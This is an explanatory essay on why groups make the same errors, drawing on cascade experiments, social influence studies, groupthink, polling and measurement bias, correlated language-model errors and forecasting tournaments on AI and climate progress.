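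The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran an early laboratory test of cascades, in which people follow earlier guesses even when their own evidence points the other way. Students took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student saw one ball drawn from the urn, and that ball pointed to the right urn two times in three. Students also knew the earlier guesses but had not seen the earlier balls. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the draws made one possible, and in some of them students settled on the wrong urn.

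People do not follow others as readily as the model predicts, though. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments and found that participants typically went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2 to 1. In the model, they do so as soon as the odds are better than even. This stubbornness costs the individual money but gives later participants more information.

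Experience changes how people interpret earlier choices, but it doesn't prevent cascades. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade in an experiment with more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals were better at judging how much an earlier choice revealed. But *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, cites the same experiment as evidence that financial professionals sometimes follow other people's wrong choices against their own information. The review also mentions patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

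### Seeing other people's estimates

A numerical estimate reveals more about a person's evidence than a yes-or-no answer does. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, estimated facts such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between answers, some groups saw the average of their members' estimates, some saw every estimate, and some saw no estimates.

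Members of groups that saw other estimates came to agree much more closely and grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. When each group's twelve estimates were ranked, the true value lay about one place further from the middle in these groups than in groups that saw no other estimates. It could even lie outside the range of estimates, so anyone who used their spread as a guide to the possible answers would be misled.

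Lorenz and colleagues conclude that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. But the identity from the ox-weighing example implies that social influence also made the individual estimates more accurate on average. If the variance of the estimates falls and the squared error of their mean stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall. Becker reports that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. The students therefore had some reason to be more confident in their own final answers, although an outsider had no reason to be more confident in the group's answer.

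In another experiment, conformity did make groups less accurate. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, asked 141 people in 23 groups to locate places on a map of London. On some questions, participants saw the average of their group's first answers before answering again. When their chance of a prize depended on their own accuracy, they moved towards that average, and the group's final average was further from the truth than when they had not seen it. When the prize depended on the group's accuracy, seeing the average changed neither the spread of their answers nor the group's error.

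If everyone in a group moves towards the group's average guess by the same proportion, the average stays the same. It changes only if some people move proportionally more than others, and whether it improves depends on who they are. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 105, 130 and 140, for an average of 125. If the most accurate person keeps their guess and the other two move halfway to the average, the new average is about 122. If only the most accurate person moves halfway, it is about 128.

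Becker describes a larger experiment, published with colleagues in 2017, in which the more accurate guessers were less influenced by other people's estimates. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Most were placed in networks of 40, where each person saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and could revise their own estimate twice. In half of these networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. The remaining participants revised their estimates without seeing other people's.

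In the equal networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43 per cent, but the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10 per cent. The individuals' average error fell by 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among people who revised their estimates alone. People whose first estimates were more accurate made smaller revisions, even after the analysis allowed for how far those estimates were from their neighbours' average, so they had more influence on the group's final mean.

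In the networks with a central person, the change in accuracy depended on that person's first estimate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 per cent when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. Agreement increased by about as much as in the equal networks, so an outsider could not have told from the final estimates whether the group had become more or less accurate.

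Equal influence isn't always better, however. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They found that equal influence made groups more accurate when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their centre, but unequal influence worked better when most estimates were low and a few were enormous. A few enormous guesses can distort a simple mean, but a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one of them, and so tends to pull the group back towards ordinary estimates.

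This explains much of why earlier studies disagreed. But unequal influence looks good here partly because success is measured by the mean. In Zurich, the first estimates of the number of murders had a mean of 838 and a median of 170, and the true number was 198. Taking the median of the first estimates would have limited the effect of the wild guesses without giving anybody extra influence.

Influence can also improve a group's answer by luck, as it did in the Zurich experiment. The typical first estimate was too low, but a few huge guesses had inflated the group's average. When students who saw that average raised their estimates towards it, they happened to move closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues say this is why the collective error fell slightly in those groups.

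None of this removes a bias that everyone shares. If all the first estimates are too high and people only move towards one another's estimates, the group's estimate cannot fall below the lowest first one. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that influence in such a crowd concentrates the estimates around the wrong value, so the error looks like agreement.

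People may even trust one another more when they share a bias. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature 25 times. They saw an accurate thermometer each time but had been told it might be unreliable. From the second round, they also saw the other members' previous estimates. Most first estimates were too low, perhaps because the higher readings seemed implausible for a room. The more a group's first errors leaned the same way, the more weight its members later gave one another's estimates (p = 0.0004). The size of a person's own first error did not affect this weight.

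One explanation is that when people start with the same misconception, their agreement seems to confirm it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the difference between the effects of shared and personal error was not quite significant (p = 0.063) and the researchers did not assign shared biases at random.

The researchers did randomly assign whether members saw the same false information. In some groups, the software altered each estimate by up to five degrees before posting it, so the other members all saw the same wrong number. In other groups, it altered the estimate separately for each viewer. Groups that saw the same wrong numbers spent 22 per cent of rounds clustered around a wrong temperature, compared with 10 per cent for the other groups. Members gave one another's estimates about the same weight in both, so the difference cannot be explained by members being more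 willing to copy. A false number that all the others see pushes them in the same direction, while separate distortions tend to cancel.

### Why discussion favours what everyone already knows

Discussion often fails to bring out the evidence that a cascade would hide, even though it lets people exchange reasons as well as conclusions. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the information. When each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, most groups chose someone else, although together they still had all the facts. Psychologists call this a **hidden profile**, because the best option is visible only to someone who combines everyone's information.

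Simple probability explains much of why groups tend to discuss facts that every member already knows. Suppose four people on a hiring committee each have a 0.3 probability of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one of them knows comes up with probability 0.3, while a fact that all four know comes up unless all four fail to mention it, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76.

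Priya now has eight strengths and Quentin four, all equally important. Everyone on the committee knows Quentin's four, but each member knows only two of Priya's, and no two members know the same ones. Before the meeting, each member prefers Quentin by four strengths to two. During the meeting, members mention an average of 3.0 of Quentin's strengths and only 2.4 of Priya's. Afterwards, each member knows all four of his and an average of 3.8 of hers, so Quentin is still slightly ahead even though Priya has twice as many strengths.

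The members of this committee make the same error because each is missing most of the evidence for the same candidate, not because anyone has reasoned badly or given in to pressure. More intelligent members would not help much, since a member cannot weigh a strength she has never heard of and has no reason to suspect that her colleagues' information differs from hers. A more thorough discussion would help. If each member mentioned each fact she knew with probability 0.6, an average of 4.8 of Priya's strengths and 3.9 of Quentin's would come up.

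In real meetings, facts that only one person knows have little effect for other reasons too. Members who agree at the outset may see no point in a long discussion, and may mention mainly what supports the candidate they already prefer. A fact that several people can confirm also seems more reliable than one that rests on a single person's word. This preference is often sensible, but it leads groups to discount the information they meet to exchange.

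### Groupthink

Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1972 to explain how able and experienced people had made some disastrous decisions together. His best-known case is the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers had supported. Janis thought that groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group that was under stress, cut off from outside opinion and led by someone who made his own preference known. He expected the members of such a group to feel invulnerable, pressure dissenters, keep their doubts to themselves and take silence for agreement.

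The case studies are weak evidence for this theory. Becker calls them anecdotal and says they cannot show that groups judge well only when their members are independent. Janis also chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, and then looked for groupthink in them. If most successful committees are just as close-knit and as hard on dissenters, those features do not explain the failures.

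Janis did examine some successes, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Kennedy handled with many of the same advisers he had during the Bay of Pigs invasion. This makes it unlikely that a lack of ability caused the earlier failure. But the two decisions differed in many ways besides how the group worked. For example, the advisers in 1962 could learn from the Bay of Pigs, and they had more reason to be careful because they faced a direct threat of nuclear war.

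Experiments have given little support to groupthink as a distinct syndrome. Close-knit groups do not consistently make worse decisions than other groups, and the symptoms need not appear together. The best-supported part of the theory is that groups tend to consider fewer options when their leader states a preference early. Normative influence could explain this, but so could informational influence, because a leader often does know more than the others.

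Separate causes may also be enough to explain Janis's own example, the Bay of Pigs invasion. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, opposed the invasion in private memos but said little against it in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence. Like many of Asch's participants, he could see that the majority was wrong but did not say so aloud.

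## Shared evidence, training and assumptions: the same error without contact

People who never meet can still make the same mistake because they share a source, method or assumption. Gaba warns in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that ten experts with similar information and techniques may tell a manager no more than two or three independent ones would. He also mentions research in which managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. If their errors were that closely correlated, ten managers would count as only about 1.6 independent ones.

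### The same misleading evidence

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a mark from a crime scene and a suspect's print came from the same finger. Other investigators' conclusions should not affect that decision, and Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) tested whether they do. As Jarrett (2006) recounts in *…And how fingerprint experts are biased by context*, the team recruited five examiners with 85 years of experience between them and gave each a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case five years earlier. The examiners did not know that the prints came from their own past cases. The researchers told them that the FBI had wrongly matched this pair after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one still called them a match.

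Examiners sometimes reverse themselves without prompting. In a 2012 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, examiners who saw the same prints again after about seven months repeated 89 per cent of their identifications. If each of the five had an 11 per cent chance of changing their answer anyway, four or more would do so in about one in 1,500 experiments. Five people are a small sample, and these prints may have been unusually hard, but the false story is very probably why so many changed their answers. It also pushed everyone who changed their answer in the same direction.

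The forensic pathologist William Oliver thinks that critics of his profession have taken this lesson too far. In *The Interpretation of Patterned Injuries in Medicolegal Death Investigation* (2017), he argues that a doctor who ignores a patient's history is committing malpractice, not avoiding bias. For example, a feverish patient's recent travel is not a physical finding, but it may suggest Ebola.

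Oliver showed medical examiners 68 photographs of injuries that he considered classic examples of their kind. He expected nearly everyone to agree, but on average only 72 per cent of the 210 people who completed the survey gave the most common answer. A later survey used 23 similar photographs and added a short history and laboratory findings. Agreement on the median question rose from 77 to 98 per cent. Participants' confidence rose from 79 to 90 per cent.

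Oliver concludes that pathologists need the history. A survey between these two supports his view, because people who had departed from the consensus mostly blamed ambiguity in the photograph and seldom believed in a different diagnosis. But agreement would also rise if the histories were misleading and everyone believed them. Oliver measured agreement rather than accuracy, and did not independently verify the cause of each injury. The most common answer can be wrong, as it was for a set of ice-pick wounds that people most often attributed to a double-edged dagger. A better test would use injuries whose cause is certain, and attach a true history to some photographs and a false one to others.

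Even relevant information makes people's errors more alike if they all depend on it. Three pathologists who rely on the same police report that a child fell downstairs will all be wrong if the report is false, even if such reports usually make each of them more accurate.

### The same method

Polls of the same election tend to miss in the same direction, even though polling organisations interview different people and chance in sampling therefore affects each poll separately. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) found this by comparing 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what their stated margins of error implied. The error shared by polls of the same election averaged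 about 2 points in absolute value.

These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. If the common part follows a normal distribution, an average size of 2 points corresponds to a root-mean-square size of about 2.5. Dividing the square of 2.5 by the square of 3.5 gives a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the roughly seven polls per election carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones. A newspaper that averaged seven polls of 800 people and allowed only for random sampling error would expect to miss by about 0.7 points, but it would typically miss by about 2.7.

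Pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, and they use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. Suppose graduates make up 35 per cent of voters but 45 per cent of those who answer polls. A candidate has the support of 60 per cent of graduates and 45 per cent of everyone else. Her true support is 50.25 per cent, but pollsters who do not correct for education will find 51.75 per cent on average, however many people they interview.

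In the 2016 US presidential election, many state polls did not correct for having too many graduates in their samples, and they understated Donald Trump's support. Most pollsters made the correction in 2020 but still overstated Joe Biden's lead by about 4 points. Adding a few points for the Republicans each time would not reliably fix this, because the polls understated Barack Obama's lead in 2012.

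Polls also share some error through contact, since a pollster who sees other pollsters' figures may hesitate to publish an outlier, but this does not explain why the first polls were wrong.

Researchers who use different instruments can also make the same error. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s and early 1940s. One team used a rotating mirror, which turned slightly while the light travelled to a fixed mirror and back. Other physicists varied the brightness of a beam, sent it along two paths of different lengths, and compared the arrival of the two signals electronically. The modern value is about 299,792 kilometres per second.

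| Measurement | Method | Result, km/s | Error, km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 | −18 |
| Anderson, 1937 | Two light paths | 299,771 ± 15 | −21 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | Two light paths | 299,771 ± 10 | −21 |
| Anderson, 1941 | Two light paths | 299,776 ± 14 | −16 |

The four results lie within 5 kilometres per second of one another, and each is at least 16 too low. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is higher by about four times that uncertainty.

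Birge later examined eight results that six investigators had obtained by four methods. The results agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated uncertainties. He suggested that a physicist whose result is far from the accepted value looks for faults in the apparatus, and stops looking once the result comes close. If so, the investigators shared a rule for deciding when to stop, even though their instruments differed. This case also involves some copying, because they knew the accepted value from one another's publications, but they did not have to meet or give in to anyone.

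British engineers helped expose the error in the official speed of light during the Second World War while working on a different problem, guiding bombers by radar. They timed radar signals to locate the aircraft, and the official value produced consistent discrepancies. A value of 299,787.6 km/s largely removed them. An engineer who trusted the official value more than the radar would have kept looking for faults in the equipment.

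Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values of several constants and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had pointed to one reason. A laboratory often bases its error estimate on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. If the apparatus reads too low, it will do so every time, and the close agreement between readings will make the result look precise.

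The problem extends beyond old physics. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in fields including medicine, particle physics and toxicology. If errors followed a normal distribution and researchers stated them correctly, two results would differ by more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Such disagreements were up to 100,000 times more common than that. This test misses errors that laboratories share, because it detects errors only when results disagree, so the four measurements in the table would easily pass it.

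### Selection into a field

Members of a field may have thought alike before they joined it. In 2003, Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier tested the common belief that training makes economists selfish, using records of whether students at the University of Zurich had given money to two social funds. Studying economics did not make students less generous. The difference between economics students and others came from who had chosen the subject.

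People's choice of field can skew opinion within it in the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of able graduates believe a theory if it is true and 40 per cent believe it if it is false, so their opinion is some evidence. Now suppose believers are nine times as likely as sceptics to become specialists in the theory. If it is true, 93 per cent of the specialists will believe it, and if it is false, 86 per cent will. An outsider therefore learns very little from hearing that about nine in ten specialists accept the theory, even if the specialists are all brilliant and formed their opinions independently.

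Doctors who treat prostate cancer may be a real example. In 2000, Floyd Fowler and colleagues published a survey of American urologists, who operate on the disease, and radiation oncologists, who irradiate it. For men whose cancer had not spread and who could expect to live at least another ten years, 93 per cent of the urologists preferred to remove the prostate, while 72 per cent of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy were equally good.

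A British trial later randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. After 15 years, about 3 per cent had died of the disease, with no clear difference between the three groups. So the urologists' near-unanimity was a poor guide to which treatment would save more lives.

Selection is only one possible reason urologists favour surgery. They also train as surgeons, earn their living from operations and see their own patients recover. To find out how much selection contributes, researchers would have to ask medical students for their opinions before they choose a speciality, then record which one they enter. Whatever the cause, a second urologist is likely to recommend surgery too, so a patient would learn more from a radiation oncologist's opinion.

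### Assumptions that nobody present questions

A group may also share an assumption that none of its members has considered a matter of opinion. Such assumptions are central to the philosopher Helen Longino's account of scientific objectivity in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argues that an observation supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions about how the two are connected, so people who accept different assumptions can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same observation.

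One of her cases is the chipped stones that early humans or their ancestors left behind. Many anthropologists took them to be hunting tools made by men, and thought that hunting had driven the development of intelligence and cooperation. In the 1970s others, many of them women, proposed that women had made such tools to gather and prepare plants. The stones fitted both accounts. They were evidence for male hunting only if one assumed that changes in men's behaviour had driven human evolution, and the stones could not be used to test that assumption.

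Longino thinks the critics' gathering hypothesis also depended on assumptions about women's behaviour, in much the same way. She argues that people are badly placed to criticise an assumption they do not notice they are making, and that they usually notice it only when someone who does not share it objects. If everyone in a field shares the assumption, the usual checks will not reveal it, because colleagues can repeat the measurements, correct the arithmetic and review the paper while relying on it themselves.

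Better evidence can partly settle such disputes without anybody new joining the field. Wear on a stone's edge may show whether its owner cut meat or plants, but not whether the owner was a man or a woman. Somebody also has to doubt the usual interpretation before anyone thinks of looking for evidence against it. Most shared assumptions are probably true, which is consistent with Longino's argument, and research would be impossible if scientists had to defend all of them at once. But scientists' agreement on a conclusion is not a separate reason to believe the assumptions they all used to reach it.

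### Language models, and a trap in measuring shared error

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Different companies' models usually answer without consulting one another, but they learn from much of the same material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Wrong answers chosen at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

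*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro counted a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The average correlation between the errors of each pair of models was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

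But forecasters with no shared bias at all could produce a correlation that high. An error of this kind has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − true chance) + (true chance − outcome)

Part of a forecast's error comes from the forecaster's misjudgement of the probability, and the rest comes from the event's own unpredictability, which is the same for everyone forecasting it. Suppose many events each have a 50 per cent chance of happening, and two forecasters give probabilities that are right on average but vary independently by about 10 percentage points. Both forecasts will be about 50 points too low whenever an event happens and about 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. The shared unpredictability has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while each forecaster's misjudgement has a variance of only 0.1² = 0.01, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. Both are excellent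 forecasters, and either could reduce the correlation only by forecasting worse.

Spiro's data allow a rough correction. The human forecasters on Metaculus were much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183. If the humans' combined forecast was each event's true chance, unpredictability accounts for 0.084 of the models' error variance, which totals about 0.16 after their average errors are removed. That alone would make the models' errors correlate at about 0.5. The remaining errors would also correlate at about 0.5, so the models probably do share mistakes, though the 0.77 figure does not measure how many. The correction is approximate, partly because the models may have seen some of the outcomes during training.

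Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors in earlier research. The comparison is fair only if those people answered similar questions, because the errors of people forecasting the same yes-or-no events would also correlate partly because the events are unpredictable. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

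Newer models have since replaced the three that Spiro tested. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides a more recent measurement, which avoids the trap by using questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities with a definite value. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 529 such questions to 15 fairly small models that were free to download. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 was wrong by one.

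The errors in two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, thirty answers count as about 1.65 independent ones. The correlation was 0.91 for two answers from the same model, and averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by less than 2 per cent. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a typical model repeated every time it answered the same question.

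Even when questions have definite answers, a wrong answer key can make everyone who is compared with it appear to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the key and found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the questions, but concluded that these were not the main source of the correlation. They could not tell whether the models had learned the same misconceptions from similar text or whether something in the questions had misled them all.

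## Whether proven good judgement protects a group: evidence from forecasting

High intelligence and professional training do not stop people from making the same mistake, but people with a record of being right might be less prone to it. Forecasting is the best place to test this, because forecasters state a probability before anyone knows the answer and are each scored against the outcome, regardless of what their colleagues think.

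The usual measure is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

### Reputation is a poor substitute for a record

Most professions keep no such scores, and people judge experts by their standing instead. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well standing predicts performance among 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, the experts introduced themselves and privately rated how well they expected themselves and the others to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed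 their estimates and answered again.

The experts largely agreed on how good each of them was. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and agreement was strong even where most people were strangers who had heard about one another for only a minute or so. But these ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

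Each workshop had at most 25 people, so a modest relationship between rating and accuracy could easily have gone undetected. After the discussion, higher-rated people were more accurate in five of the six workshops. Combining the six results gives a correlation of about 0.18, which would explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

The group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its highest-rated member's answers, or more accurate. This comparison slightly favours the group, because Burgman and colleagues used that member's answers from before the discussion, and discussion made people more accurate in every workshop.

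### Selection, training and teams

The Good Judgment Project kept the kind of records these experts lacked. It was a research team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast events such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a tutorial on probability and some to teams that could debate their forecasts online. Each year they named the most accurate 2 per cent **superforecasters** and put them in elite teams for the following year. Some had no doubt been lucky, but that luck would not have helped them with the next year's questions.

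Training, teams and selection were all associated with better scores. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model to find out why in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They illustrate its three components with a game. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Someone who sees neither flip should say 25 per cent, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875.

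| Forecaster | Forecast | Average forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: sees the first flip | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 25% | 0.125 |
| Informed but biased: also thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 60% after heads, 0% after tails | 30% | 0.130 |
| Noisy: sees an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 25% | 0.250 |

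For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine that everything relevant adds up to a hidden quantity, Z*, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster has only an impression of it, Z. They define

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The covariance measures how much Z and Z* rise and fall together. The variance of Z* is 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience). The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of the bias and noise in their impressions, so they do not correct for them.

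The researchers estimated these quantities from the forecasts in effect 30 days before each outcome. To work out how much bias, information and noise each contributed to an improvement, they changed the three one at a time from one group's value to the other's, noted how much the expected Brier score fell at each step, and averaged the results over all six possible orders. The table converts these contributions into shares of the total improvement.

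| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 and 0.16 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Untrained people: alone and in teams | 0.22 and 0.18 | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Trained people: alone and in teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 30% | 19% | 51% |
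| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Training improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates. Noise reduction also accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage. Untrained individuals overestimated the probability of change, with a bias of +0.36 on the model's scale. The superforecasters' bias was −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to +0.12, so they may have had no such bias.

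Reducing noise helps a person working alone more than it helps a group. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging the forecasts of many ordinary people therefore already provides part of the benefit of using superforecasters.

The model's "noise" also includes some errors that people share. Suppose a hundred forecasters each say 50 per cent or zero depending on the toss of a coin. If each watches a different coin, their average forecast will be close to 25 per cent and will score about 0.19. If they all watch the same coin, they will all give the same forecast, and their average will score 0.25, as each of them does. The model counts the errors in both cases as noise, because the coins are unrelated to the outcome. So a fall in noise does not by itself show that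 forecasters' errors have become less alike. Members of a team who see one another's forecasts may become less erratic partly by converging.

Superforecasters developed a shared bias of their own. About ten days before an outcome, they began, on average, to underestimate the chance of change, and they became more biased than ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying too hard to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5 per cent chance but reports 0.5 per cent gains slightly whenever it doesn't happen, which is nearly always. Those small gains might be enough for first place, so every leading competitor is tempted to do the same.

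All the questions in this analysis were open for 180 days or less. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), an earlier study of political experts found that both specialists and generalists were less accurate about events further in the future. Superforecasters' results on short-term questions might therefore be weak evidence of how they would do over several years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

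A longer test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Over about four months they made forecasts about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong?* The first three are scores on standard tests, so their probabilities are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

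| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

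Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Combining forecasts still helped. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it at roughly the 84th percentile if scores followed a normal distribution. The participants could still have shared an error about AI, since it would affect only a few of the questions.

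Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no judgement, predicting no change and extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

### Four surprises or one

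The AI results are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the institute highlighted these four after it knew the answers. Even well-calibrated forecasters should expect a few surprises among 38 questions.

The four results also have related causes, since general progress in language models probably contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would happen. At the other extreme, if AI could win gold only if it also did this well on the other three tests, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, 2.3 per cent, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

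The truth must lie between these extremes. An event with a probability of 1 in 12 is not very surprising, so the experts may just have been unlucky. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' results, but if the four results amount to a single surprise, they are not enough to establish a bias.

Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on all four AI questions and both climate questions, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They had earned their title on questions of which only about one in five ended in change. Selecting people for accuracy on such questions may favour those who expect little change, which would give superforecasters a shared bias that could not be detected from their record. This bias cannot explain all their errors, because they still overestimated progress in climate technology.

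The results so far do not settle whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

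### Later forecasts of AI progress

If the 2022 forecasts were just unlucky, other forecasts of AI should have been too high about as often as too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. One of the four questions in the 2022 tournament was also about MATH, so the two results are not fully independent. The error was not universal, because the combined forecast from the website Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

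The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the test is coarse, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

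The same thing happened the following spring with a measure from the evaluator METR, which tracks how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The longest time was 1.5 hours when a survey of experts and superforecasters opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

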